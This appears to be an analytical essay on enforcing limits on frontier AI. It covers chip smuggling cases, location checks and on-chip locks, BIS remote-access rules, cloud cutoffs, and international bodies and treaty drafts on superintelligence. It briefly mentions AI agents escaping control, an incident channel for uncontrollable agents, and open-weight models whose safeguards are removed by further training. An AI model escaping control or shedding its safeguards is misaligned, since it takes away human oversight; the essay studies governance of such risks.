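Once chips leave the factory, they are easier to hide than data centres. The largest recent American case concerns servers worth about $2.5 billion, which a company in Southeast Asia bought in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors say the servers then went to China in unmarked boxes. At least $510 million worth allegedly went between late April and mid-May 2025, according to The Vanguard USA's *Broker pleads guilty in $2.5B Nvidia server diversion case*.

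According to the indictment, the smugglers filled a warehouse with thousands of dummy servers before a Commerce Department inspection, using a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers. The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* reported that Ting-Wei Sun, a broker linked to the server maker Super Micro, also lied to the inspecting officer. Sun pleaded guilty to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls. Super Micro is not a defendant, but its co-founder Yih-Shyan Liaw has been charged and has not pleaded guilty.

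Other cases are similar. Federal agents arrested the owner of a California technology company for allegedly smuggling servers worth more than $300 million to China (Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China*). A November 2025 indictment described a route through Thailand and Malaysia (Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*). EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) compares five prosecutions and describes companies that looked legitimate, falsely labelled goods, and an inspection involving 2,107 servers.

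American police could arrest Liaw, but a third defendant, who managed sales in Super Micro's Taiwan office, remains a fugitive. A conviction won't bring back servers already running in China. The prosecutions may deter other brokers if investigators hear about their deals. A bill that has passed the Senate would pay informants 10 to 30 per cent of the fines that result from their reports (*Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*).

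### Checking where a chip is

The dummy servers fooled an inspector because they looked like the real ones. A signal from the chip itself would be harder to fake. In the method Ansari describes, a trusted computer at a known location sends the chip a coded challenge and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If the round trip takes t milliseconds, the chip can be at most 150 × t kilometres away.

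Suppose a computer in Singapore sends a chip a message and receives the reply after 5 milliseconds. The chip must be within 750 kilometres, so it can't be on the Chinese mainland, which is more than 2,000 kilometres away. A reply after 30 milliseconds proves much less, because a slow network in Singapore could cause the same delay. If the chip doesn't reply at all, it may be in China or merely switched off. Someone who extracted the secret key from a chip in Shenzhen could also answer for it from Singapore.

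Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen such computers would cost less than $1 million over several years. He rates the software version as feasible in the near term but says strong protection against tampering still needs research.

The feasibility of chip tracking is disputed. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking requirements in the proposed Chip Security Act "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, said representatives of Nvidia, a member of the association, had told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this". Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not confirm his account, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

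The bill requires less than the argument suggests. A House committee approved it 42 to 0 in March 2026, in a version that did not force companies to install location tracking or a remote off-switch (ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026)). The Commerce Department would have a year to choose among mechanisms, including periodic audits. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), a blogger who says she has no legal training, objects that periodic visits give a smuggler time to prepare. Sun's warehouse suggests that she is right. Short-notice inspections would help, but inspections abroad need the host state's permission.

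On 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require specialised cloud companies outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can record processors' locations for US government audits (Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*). No law yet required this, but Congress was about to settle the text of one.

Even perfect tracking shows only where a chip is. A server in Johor would pass every location check even if a company in Shanghai were using all of its computing power remotely.

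### A foreign customer who rents compute

Renting computing power became popular with Chinese companies because American rules seemed to allow it. In October 2023 BIS banned exports of advanced chips to third countries if they were "for an entity" headquartered in China. It was unclear whether the ban applied when a Chinese company only rented the chips' computing power. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then rose into the top ten importers of AI chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

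INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, reportedly rented about 2,300 Nvidia chips in Indonesia in a deal worth up to $100 million. The Indonesian operator bought the chips only after finding its Chinese customer, according to Telepolis.pl's *USA przykręcają śrubę Chinom. To ich zaboli*.

Since 19 November 2026, supplying advanced chips anywhere in the world has required an American licence if the supplier knows that a data centre will use them to provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country, or to those companies' foreign subsidiaries. BIS (2026) presented the new rule, section 744.24 of the export regulations, as a way to stop companies from circumventing the existing limits on shipments.

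The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, BIS's measure of computing power. This is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals about 760 H100s. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives a similar figure of 750. At 40 per cent of their peak speed, 750 H100s would need more than ten years to perform the 10^26 operations that bring a developer under California's SB 53. The rule therefore covers many customers who could not train a frontier model. It counts networked data centres together, which makes it harder for customers to avoid the threshold by splitting a large cluster.

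US export controls also apply to chips that are already abroad. If a Malaysian operator bought H100s for local customers and now wants to rent some of them to a company from Shenzhen, BIS treats the change of use as a "transfer (in-country)" that requires a licence, even though no chip moves. Operators that already served such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get one. The requirement applies even to operators that had no part in importing the chips, and to American-owned data centres (WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026)). Systems that only recommend products or content are exempt.

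WilmerHale doubts that BIS has the statutory authority for all of this. BIS had long advised that cloud computing fell outside its regulations, and had asked Congress for a law to change that. The House passed one, the Remote Access Security Act, by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026 (Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026)), but the Senate did not take it up before BIS acted. BIS also maintains that some rentals have been illegal since 2023, at least where a restricted company was the main user of a data centre. A court might accept the new rule for chips sold from now on but refuse to punish companies for relying on BIS's earlier advice.

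If the Malaysian operator ignores the rule, American officers can't enter its building. BIS can cut off its future supply of chips, and expects exporters to treat a data centre's refusal to identify its customers as a warning sign, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). It can also put pressure on the host state. Chips bound for Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil now generally need a licence unless the recipient is American, and Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for approved entities. BIS has also threatened to impose import restrictions on countries that tolerate evasion, according to The Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026).

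Malaysia has begun to use its own authority. Its trade minister said in November that data centres would have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use. Malaysia can check those figures on site, and BIS would have difficulty obtaining them from an unwilling operator without Malaysia's help.

### Which American measures are in force

Only the first measure in the table was law in early December 2026. Eastland reported that on 3 December the last congressional leader whose approval was needed agreed to put three of the bills into the annual defence act, which Congress has passed every year for half a century.

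| Measure | Main content | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| BIS's remote-access rule | Licences for chips in data centres that serve Chinese and certain other companies | In force since 19 November |
| Chip Security Act | Location tracking or stock checks for exported AI chips | Agreed for the defence act |
| AI Overwatch Act | No sales of the better AI chips to China for at least 18 months, and limits on remote access | Agreed for the defence act |
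| Match Act | Tighter limits on chipmaking equipment | Agreed for the defence act |
| Remote Access Security Act | Express authority for BIS over remote access | Passed the House, not the Senate |
| Stop Stealing our Chips Act | Rewards for informants | Passed the Senate, awaiting the House |

The Match Act shows how much the United States still depends on other governments. The version introduced in April gave allies 150 days to adopt similar limits before the United States applied the foreign direct product rule to their companies (Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China's Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology* (2026)). The December version also starts with negotiations. Dutch customs officers would enforce a Dutch export ban on ASML where the company makes its machines, so an agreement with the Dutch government is more useful to the United States than claiming authority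 over ASML from abroad.

### A company's data centre abroad

An American company that owns a data centre in Ireland is subject to both Irish and American jurisdiction. Ireland has authority over the building, the staff and the power supply, while the United States has authority over the parent company, whose engineers may be able to run the machines from California.

The same conflict arose over stored data. In 2013 American prosecutors served Microsoft with a warrant for emails on a server in Dublin. Microsoft refused, and a federal appeals court ruled in its favour in 2016. Two years later Congress passed the CLOUD Act, which requires American providers to hand over data under their control wherever they store it. Microsoft could retrieve the emails from its offices in the United States, so American officials did not need to act in Ireland.

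An order to stop a training run could work the same way, as the export-control order on two Claude models did for users abroad. The method fails if the Irish staff refuse to cooperate and disconnect the machines from head office. It also fails if an Irish court orders the company to keep the service running, since the company must then break one state's law. It will probably obey the state where it has more to lose, which for most American developers is the United States, but the host state ultimately controls what happens inside the building.

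### Data embassies

A host state can give up part of that authority by treaty. Estonia keeps backup copies of important state databases in a data centre in Luxembourg so that its government can keep working after an invasion or a cyberattack. Under a 2017 agreement, still in force, Luxembourg's officials may not enter the Estonian area without Estonia's consent. The site remains Luxembourg's territory but has an immunity much like an embassy's.

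Bahrain's 2018 law on cloud services for foreign customers, which is in force, lets the customer's home state apply its own law to data stored in Bahrain. The law covers only the data, so Bahrain keeps jurisdiction over the building and the chips. In April 2025, Saudi Arabia published a broader draft, the Global AI Hub Law, for consultation. It would allow foreign governments to have data centres in the kingdom that operate under their own law. As a proposal, it granted no immunity by itself.

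Immunity arrangements designed for data backups could cause trouble if a state extended them to frontier training. Suppose a developer from state A trains a model at an immune site in state B. B's inspectors couldn't enter, while A would have legal authority over the site but no police nearby. If A wanted its developer to win a race, it would have no reason to use its right to enter. B could still cut the power from outside, although that might break the agreement. A treaty could avoid this by reserving B's right to inspect the site and shut it down in an emergency. An agreement between A and B wouldn't exempt the site's chips from American export controls.

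### Two studies of what is feasible

Ansari, a computer scientist at the University of Chester, published two surveys in 2026 of the tools governments might use. The first, published in April, covers hardware. He reviewed policy and engineering literature from 2022 to 2026, grouped the proposals into 20 mechanisms for monitoring, verification and enforcement, and rated each from deployable now to speculative. Where sources disagreed, he chose the more cautious rating. The table gives his ratings for the seven enforcement mechanisms and adds a last column showing who would have to act.

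| Mechanism | Rating by Ansari | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting off a cloud customer | Deployable now | The cloud provider |
| Export controls on chips | Deployable now | The exporting state |
| Licences for large training runs | Deployable now as a reporting duty; needs research if built into chips | A regulator |
| Controls on chipmaking equipment | Deployable now; near-term for full control of production | The states where the suppliers are |
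| Limits on linking chips into clusters | Near-term outside the chip; speculative inside it | Data centres or chip makers |
| Off-switches in chips | Needs research | Whoever holds the keys |
| Remote slowdown or shutdown | Needs research; politically speculative | Whoever holds the keys |

The April study finds that treaties to limit AI training would depend most on the least mature tools, such as on-chip counters that measure computation. Older methods are more mature. Ansari rates physical inspection, for example, as deployable now, though it is labour-intensive and not continuous.

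The second survey, in September, covers inference, which means running a model after training. Ansari (2026) argues in *Beyond Training* that rules based on training compute miss part of the danger. A developer might match the abilities of a model trained with 10^26 operations by training with 10^24 and letting the model work longer on each answer. He rated 20 more mechanisms using documentation from four vendors and found that 15 rest on technology already in commercial use. He assessed separately whether the mechanisms would withstand an opponent, and found none adequate against a highly capable state that ran the model itself.

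The September study rates five of the seven enforcement mechanisms as primary levers for a domestic regulator. It also says that a consortium cannot allocate jurisdiction. For instance, a group of cloud companies could agree on common rules for suspending customers, but could not decide which country's courts should hear a customer's complaint.

These ratings are one author's judgements. A second rater checked a random sample of seven of the 20 readiness ratings in the September study. The two raters agreed exactly on five and differed by one step on the other two, where the second rater was more cautious. Ansari reports an agreement score of 0.74, where 1 is perfect agreement, but the score falls to 0.53 if one-step differences count as full disagreements. The second rater did not check the lever ratings, which depend more on legal and political judgement.

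### Cloud providers and chip locks as enforcers

Cutting off a cloud customer is the only mechanism in the table that a private company can use today without a state's help. A provider can suspend a customer on another continent within minutes, without going to court or sending anyone across a border. In September 2025, Microsoft disabled some services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry, without any government order, after press reports that the unit had stored recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. This raises the question of why a company would need a state to stop a reckless developer.

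Without a law, nobody can make an unwilling provider act, and a customer can move to another provider. The Israeli unit reportedly planned to transfer its data to Amazon. Nvidia now refuses to sell to buyers that rent more than half of their chips to Chinese companies, according to NDTV Profit's *Nvidia's New 50% China Rule*, but it warned when announcing this that both sides could face legal action. A law can impose the same duty on every provider within a state's authority, including those that would gain from taking the customer.

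Customers also need somewhere to appeal when a provider is wrong. In July 2025, after the EU imposed sanctions on Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, Microsoft cut off the company's service. The sanctions did not bind Nayara in India. Nayara sued in the Delhi High Court, and Microsoft restored the service within days. Private arbitration could also handle such complaints, but only if the contract provided for it, and the provider's decision would stand until someone brought a case.

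Locks built into chips would reach further than controls on cloud accounts because they would also work in a developer's own data centre. In one design that Ansari describes, thousands of small circuits on each chip count down an allowance of computing. When the allowance runs out, the chip stops until it receives a new coded licence. Each circuit needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 circuits would use about 0.5 per cent of an H100's 80 billion transistors. Such a lock meets the compulsion test without police because it works even if the developer refuses to cooperate.

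Whoever holds the keys would have power over data centres in every country. If Nvidia held them, the United States could order it to withhold licences from a Malaysian operator, and Malaysia could do nothing except seize the disabled chips. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected tracking and shutdown functions in its H20 chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had such functions. A real lock would confirm the suspicion and give China another reason to build its own chips.

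Several governments could share the keys so that no single one could disable a chip. Ansari rates joint control of training runs as speculative, and nobody has built a prototype. Designers would have to decide what happens when a government doesn't respond to a licence request. Treating silence as refusal would let any member stop everyone's chips, while treating it as consent would deprive a slow member of its veto. An operator that lost its licence by mistake would also need a quick hearing, because its chips might stop long before an ordinary court could rule.

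Locks would not affect chips already in use. By one estimate, developing them would take 18 months to four years, and wide adoption would take another four years. If work started now, most chips might have locks between 2032 and 2034. A regulator could require owners to retire older chips sooner, but it would first have to find those chips.

Open-weight models weaken both kinds of private enforcement. They run without an account, and Ansari finds that further training can remove their built-in safeguards. A cloud provider can still suspend a customer who runs such a model on its machines. If the operator uses its own unlocked chips, stopping the model requires entering the building or cutting the power, and in most places only the host state can authorise that.

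## What international bodies can do and what they leave to states

Officials who can enter a data centre by force work for states. International organisations employ inspectors, auditors and judges, but hardly any employ police. States create these organisations and decide their powers, and few governments want foreign officials to be able to arrest their citizens or seize their property. An organisation can therefore inspect a site that a state opens to it, certify that a state meets a standard, or decide that a state has broken a rule. If the state refuses to comply, it is up to the other member states to act.

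The limit is political and has exceptions. After the 1999 war, the UN Security Council put Kosovo under a UN mission that made laws, appointed judges and ran police and prisons. While it governed, the mission was a public body with territorial authority. It could govern because NATO troops held the territory and other states lent it police officers. The main proposals for AI would give international bodies far less power. They leave compulsion to the member states and differ mostly in what those states would withhold from a violator.

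### Certifying states

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization (IAIO) that would oversee states and leave companies to national regulators. The IAIO would set minimum standards, then certify each state whose laws met them and whose regulator could enforce those laws. A standard might require states to license models trained with more than 10^24 operations, the companies that train them, and data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. A small state could ask the IAIO to monitor its companies, but the state would still impose any penalty. The scheme covers only civilian AI.

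The members would enforce the standards through trade by refusing imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified states. They could also stop exporting chips and other inputs to those states. Each member would act at its own border, so none would have to enter an uncertified state.

In the example of the developer in three states, A's regulator would decide whether the update was a new model that needed testing. The IAIO would examine how A handled the case, including whether its regulator had the powers and staff to investigate and whether it used them. A would probably not lose its certificate over one bad decision. But if A kept protecting its national champion, the IAIO could withdraw the certificate. C would then close its market to the developer and to A's other AI companies, including the careful ones, and B would stop exporting chips to A. B and C would have agreed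 beforehand to act on the IAIO's finding, so the three states would not have to agree that there was a breach.

The sanction's effectiveness depends on how many states apply it. Suppose state A's AI companies earn $20 billion a year in the member states, and A values its freedom to ignore the standards at $15 billion a year. If every member closes its market, A loses $20 billion a year and has a reason to comply. If members that account for 40 per cent of those earnings keep buying, A loses only $12 billion and keeps ignoring the standards.

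Trager and colleagues would make enforcement a condition of certification, so a state that kept buying from A could lose its own certificate. Normally each state hopes that others will punish a violator so that it doesn't have to. Under this rule, punishment would happen by default, and states would have to organise to prevent it. The rule would make the agreement harder to launch, and the departure of one large market could lead to further exits. If A were the United States, C would have to give up most of the best models, and A could retaliate by cutting off C's supply of chips.

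### Aviation, shipping and money laundering

The proposal borrows from three existing bodies that assess states. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) and the International Maritime Organization (IMO) are UN agencies. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 founded in 1989, sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing.

| Body | What it assesses | Sanction | Who carries it out |
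|---|---|---|---|
| ICAO | How well a state supervises its airlines and airports | Bans on the state's airlines | Other states' aviation authorities |
| IMO | Whether a state meets shipping standards | Refusal of entry, detention of ships, extra inspections | Other states' port officials |
| FATF | A state's laws on money laundering and how well they work | A place on a public "grey" or "black" list, which can bring extra checks and restrictions on payments | Banks and their national regulators |

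The US Federal Aviation Administration assesses other countries against ICAO's standards and can keep a country's airlines out of the United States. States can also act without waiting for ICAO. In 2015 Britain stopped flights to and from Sharm el-Sheikh after an airliner that had taken off from there crashed in the Sinai.

Trager and colleagues point to these bodies' records as evidence that the model works. Aviation accidents fell from 41 in 1944, when states founded ICAO, to 23 in 2019, although passenger numbers grew many thousandfold. Aircraft also became far more reliable, so ICAO's work doesn't explain the whole fall. The share of countries complying with FATF's recommendations rose from 36 per cent in 2012 to 76 per cent in 2022. That is better evidence that these bodies can put pressure on governments, but it doesn't show that criminals launder less money.

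Airlines and shipping companies have to enter a country to serve it, but an AI developer can serve customers there from abroad. FATF is therefore the closer comparison, since money also crosses borders electronically. Its lists have an effect because banks need licences and correspondent banks in countries that take the lists seriously. Payment companies and cloud providers could play a similar role for AI if their governments required them to.

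### Nuclear safeguards and the veto

Many proposals take the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as their model because its inspectors enter nuclear sites. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons declare their nuclear material and let the agency verify it. Besides visiting sites, the agency uses more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals, according to a passage quoted in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft agreement on AI.

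If inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency find that a state has broken its safeguards agreement, they report to the director general, who passes the report to the agency's 35-state Board of Governors. The Board can call on the state to remedy the breach and must report a finding of non-compliance to the Security Council. It can also suspend the state's privileges or demand the return of material the agency supplied, but none of these measures stops a state that has its own material and no longer wants the agency's help.

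The UN Security Council can impose sanctions or authorise force. Either decision needs nine of fifteen votes and no vote against from China, France, Russia, Britain or the United States. The UN then relies on its members, whose customs officers stop the goods and whose banks freeze the money. The Charter also provided for agreements by members to make troops available to the Council, but no state has ever concluded one.

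North Korea's case shows how long international enforcement can take. In February 1993 the IAEA requested a special inspection of two suspected nuclear waste sites, and North Korea refused. The IAEA's Board of Governors found it in non-compliance on 1 April and referred the case to the UN Security Council. China opposed sanctions, and the Council only called on North Korea to cooperate. The Council imposed broad sanctions in October 2006, after North Korea had tested a nuclear bomb. In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored those sanctions.

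The veto would be an even greater obstacle for AI because the United States and China have most of the frontier developers. Each could block any sanction against itself, since the Charter makes a party to a dispute abstain from some votes on peaceful settlement but not from votes on sanctions or force. The treaty also exempts the five recognised nuclear powers from the safeguards duties it imposes on its other members. An AI agency built on the same lines might inspect countries such as Australia and Brazil but not the United States or China.

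The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran was designed so that a veto in the Security Council could not block the return of UN sanctions. If a participant complained of serious non-compliance, the earlier sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, and a permanent member that wanted the sanctions back could veto that vote. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in 2025, but Russia and China rejected the result as invalid, and nobody could make them apply the sanctions.

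### Chips in return for oversight

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes to avoid relying on the Security Council by making access to chips the reward for accepting oversight. An International AI Agency would harmonise and monitor national rules and might eventually inspect data centres. Under a separate Secure Chips Agreement, only states that complied with the agency's safeguards could import state-of-the-art AI chips. Governments would begin with a registry that gave each chip a unique number, then add random audits and, later, security features in the chips.

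Chips are easier to control in this way than nuclear equipment. Belfield notes that each dual-use item on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in the AI supply chain have one to three. A few exporting states could therefore enforce the agreement, whereas the import bans Trager proposes would need most large markets to cooperate.

But those few states would be the hardest to discipline. The agency could hardly persuade the United States to stop supplying itself, and cutting off supply would not affect chips that a state already has or can make. Belfield also proposes that the United States and its allies carry out frontier training together in a public-private partnership. The agency would then have to supervise the project of the states it relied on for enforcement. The scheme assumes that frontier models will keep needing enormous amounts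 of compute, and Belfield accepts that better algorithms or distributed training would weaken the case for it.

### The draft agreement on superintelligence

The most detailed treaty text comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that wants to halt development of AI much smarter than humans. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, a hundredth of California's threshold. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips together outside a monitored facility, and inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the chips.

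An Executive Council, with the United States and China as its first members, would govern the agreement. Any party could ask it for a challenge inspection of a suspected site, which is a short-notice inspection outside the routine ones. If the Council agreed, the host state would have to grant access within 24 hours. In the meantime, officials from another party could watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. Both the inspected state and the requesting state would have to approve the inspectors, and no state would face more than 20 such inspections a year.

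The Council would have to agree by consensus, so the United States or China could apparently block an inspection on its own soil. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which the draft takes as a model, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council vote to stop it, and neither the accuser nor the accused may vote. That rule works better against a powerful state that cheats, although no state is known to have used it since the convention took effect in 1997. Scher and colleagues partly make up for the consensus rule by letting the United States and China each run their own verification, using their intelligence services and everything the agreement's technical body collects.

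A party that suspects a breach first asks the other state for an explanation. That state must acknowledge the question within 36 hours and answer it within five days. If the matter remains unsettled, the Council can investigate. If it finds a violation, it may require extra monitoring, demand that the state give up AI hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend "protective actions". The state's own officials would still have to collect the hardware.

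Under the draft, if sanctions fail, countries could take stronger measures, using "other means at their disposal" to disrupt or slow the dangerous project. Scher and colleagues compare this to past interventions against violators of arms-control agreements. The draft also allows parties to bring a dispute if another party misuses protective actions.

The UN Charter bans the use of force between states except in self-defence or with the Security Council's approval, so an attack on a data centre without that approval would be hard to justify legally. A state that joins a treaty might consent to certain actions in advance, but the treaty can't remove the rights of a state that never joined. When Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 and called it self-defence, the Council unanimously condemned the attack. Governments convinced that superintelligence would kill everyone might attack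 anyway, and the country they attacked might have nuclear weapons.

### Disputes between states

The International Court of Justice (ICJ) can decide whether one state has breached its obligations to another, if both have consented. Only states can bring cases there, so neither a developer nor its victims can sue. A state can consent by agreeing to submit a particular dispute, by joining a treaty that sends disputes to the ICJ, or by declaring that it accepts the ICJ's jurisdiction in general. About 70 states have made the general declaration, including only one permanent member of the Security Council, Britain.

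Australia has made one too, but it could not take the United States to the Court over the Medicare portal without American consent. It would also need a claim against the American government, since OpenAI is a private company. The best basis might be the Court's 1949 ruling in the Corfu Channel case that a state must not knowingly allow its territory to be used to violate other states' rights. An AI treaty could reduce both obstacles by defining what a home state must prevent and giving the Court jurisdiction. The states most likely to be sued would have the most reason to remove the jurisdiction clause during negotiations.

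A ruling by the International Court of Justice doesn't guarantee compliance. In 1986 the Court ruled that the United States had unlawfully supported armed rebels in Nicaragua and owed the country compensation. Nicaragua asked the Security Council to call for compliance, but the United States vetoed the resolution.

The World Trade Organization (WTO) can authorise retaliatory tariffs, which are a stronger remedy, but they may not exceed the winning state's loss, and a small country's tariffs do little damage to a large economy. After Antigua won a case against American restrictions on online gambling, it asked to retaliate by $3.4 billion a year, and WTO arbitrators allowed $21 million. The WTO gave final permission in 2013, but Antigua has not used it.

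The WTO can also no longer hear appeals. The United States blocked new appointments to its Appellate Body, which has lacked the three members it needs to hear a case since December 2019. A state that loses before a panel can therefore keep the panel's report from becoming binding by filing an appeal that nobody can decide. The EU, China, Japan and other members have set up a substitute based on arbitration, but the United States has not joined.

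An uncertified state could challenge the import bans in Trager's proposal at the WTO as illegal protectionism. Trager and colleagues argue that the bans could be lawful under exceptions for protecting life and health or a state's essential security. A panel would probably weigh how important the goal is, how much the ban contributes to it, how much it restricts trade, and whether a milder measure is reasonably available. Bans based on an agreed international standard would be easier to defend than one country's own list. If C lost and appealed to the empty Appellate Body, it could keep its ban. A could then do nothing more within the WTO, but it could raise tariffs on C without the WTO's permission.

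### When the state is the violator

Suppose that A's government takes over the developer and continues a forbidden training run at a military site. A's police could stop the run, but they work for the government that ordered it. Under the Lotus rule, B and C may not send their own officials to stop it. The territorial authority that makes a state so effective against a company therefore protects A when A is the violator.

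State A's own courts, if independent, may be the best hope of restraining its government. The California judge who ruled for Anthropic restrained the Pentagon, which no foreign court could have done. But someone must first learn of the secret training run and have the right to sue, and judges tend to defer to the military.

Other states could use what they control at home. B can cut off any computing power that A's project rents on B's territory, and the chip-exporting states can stop further sales. C can close its market, but a military project doesn't need customers. Foreign courts could do little, since state immunity protects a government's official acts and much of its property.

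Prosecuting the leaders would run into the same problem. Scher and colleagues suggest that states might extend the idea of crimes against humanity to researchers who deliberately try to build superintelligence. The International Criminal Court, where such a case might go, has no police and relies on states to make arrests. In September 2024 Vladimir Putin, whom the court wants for alleged war crimes, visited Mongolia, a member of the court. Mongolia gave him an official welcome and did not arrest him.

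To overcome state A's resistance, a central body would need more force than A has. If A were a nuclear power, hardly any government would supply that force, and any government willing to supply it would want to control it. Such a body might also become an abusive government that nobody could leave. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that even the much weaker agreement they propose could help authoritarians, and they suggest multilateral controls and narrow powers to reduce that danger. They think a race to superintelligence would concentrate power far more than the agreement would.

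### The case for central enforcement and its critics

International enforcement is attractive mainly because a single lax state could undo everyone else's restraint. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months, and that if both countries paused without enforcing the pause elsewhere, the next competitor might take a couple of years. A common body could also spare states from relying on their rivals' reports.

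In *What Should be Internationalised in AI Governance?*, Dennis, Clare and colleagues (2024) judge the case for international governance by whether harm crosses borders, companies can move to laxer states, governments differ in capacity, or rules need to be compatible. They find the case strongest for overseeing compute providers, evaluating models, monitoring incidents, managing risk and labelling where content comes from. It is weaker or mixed for chip distribution, data privacy, the origin of training data, and bias. Most of the tasks in the stronger group involve setting standards and sharing information, which international bodies can do without compulsion. The finding on chip distribution is in tension with Belfield's plan for a treaty based on chip distribution.

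Leicht argues in *The Early Death of International AI Governance* that preventive agreements will fail however well researchers design them. The United States can regulate its developers at home and wants little from other countries on AI. Middle powers lack leverage, and a plan led by China would make Washington suspicious of anyone who joined. Verification would also expose secrets that both great powers regard as strategic. Governments disagree about how important AI will be and keep changing their minds, so a bargain about deepfakes or jobs may be obsolete by the time it becomes a treaty.

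He expects narrow deals after events such as a major cyberattack or the spread of dangerous models to rogue actors. He therefore wants researchers to prepare short, modular proposals that leaders could adopt at a crisis meeting. One of his examples is the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which became possible only once Britain could no longer afford the arms race and the United States had little need for more ships.

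Leicht's account of the incentives is convincing, but his alternative has a serious weakness. A state can respond to a cyberattack after it happens, but an uncontrollable AI system might leave nobody able to negotiate. Training inspectors and building chip registries also takes years, so even a deal made during a crisis would depend on preparations that governments had made before they felt the need.

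Chesterman (2026), in *Architecture Without an Architect?*, agrees that major international institutions usually follow a crisis. He adds that treaties bind governments, while a handful of private companies decide what to build, how fast, with which safeguards, and when to release it. In the UN's Global Digital Compact of 2024, states committed to making their digital laws comply with international law, but only "called on" technology companies to respect human rights. Chesterman was the principal researcher for the UN's advisory body on AI when it wrote its final report that year.

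Chesterman is right about who makes the decisions, but that doesn't mean the companies could resist a determined home state. He stresses that states still control markets, infrastructure and chips. In June the Commerce Department overrode Anthropic's decision to release two models within hours. Governments often lack the knowledge to decide in time and the will to act against companies on which their economies depend. An international body could help with the knowledge, but the will has to come from the home state, since a treaty binds a developer only through that state's laws.

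### Where the talks stand

The UN's own efforts are limited to discussion and research. The non-binding Compact created a policy dialogue and a scientific panel, which met for the first time in July 2026, according to Chesterman. Neither can inspect a company or impose a sanction.

The United States and China agreed on more specific steps when Xi Jinping visited Washington in September. They would hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and set up a channel for reporting incidents. China's foreign ministry listed both in an eight-point consensus (Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*). The White House announcement gave no start date for the channel and did not define which incidents it would cover or what each side would have to share (InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026)).

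On 10 November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the US and China expected to compare methods for testing advanced models before release. He expected their AI dialogue to advance at a meeting between Trump and Xi in Shenzhen, on the sidelines of a summit on 18 and 19 November, according to Head Topics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026). Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* lists possible subjects including uncontrollable AI agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups. China also wants the UN to have a central role in AI governance.

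None of this gives either country a right to inspect the other or punish a breach. It is closer to the narrow deals Leicht predicts than to the treaty others want. Even so, a warning that an AI agent had escaped could stop one government from mistaking an accident for an attack.

The channel will also need each government to compel companies at home to report. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would first need domestic systems requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents. They would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one warns the other. In the United States, the reporting duties written specifically for frontier developers are in state laws, so the federal official responsible for warning China may have to rely on California officials or the company itself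 for the information.
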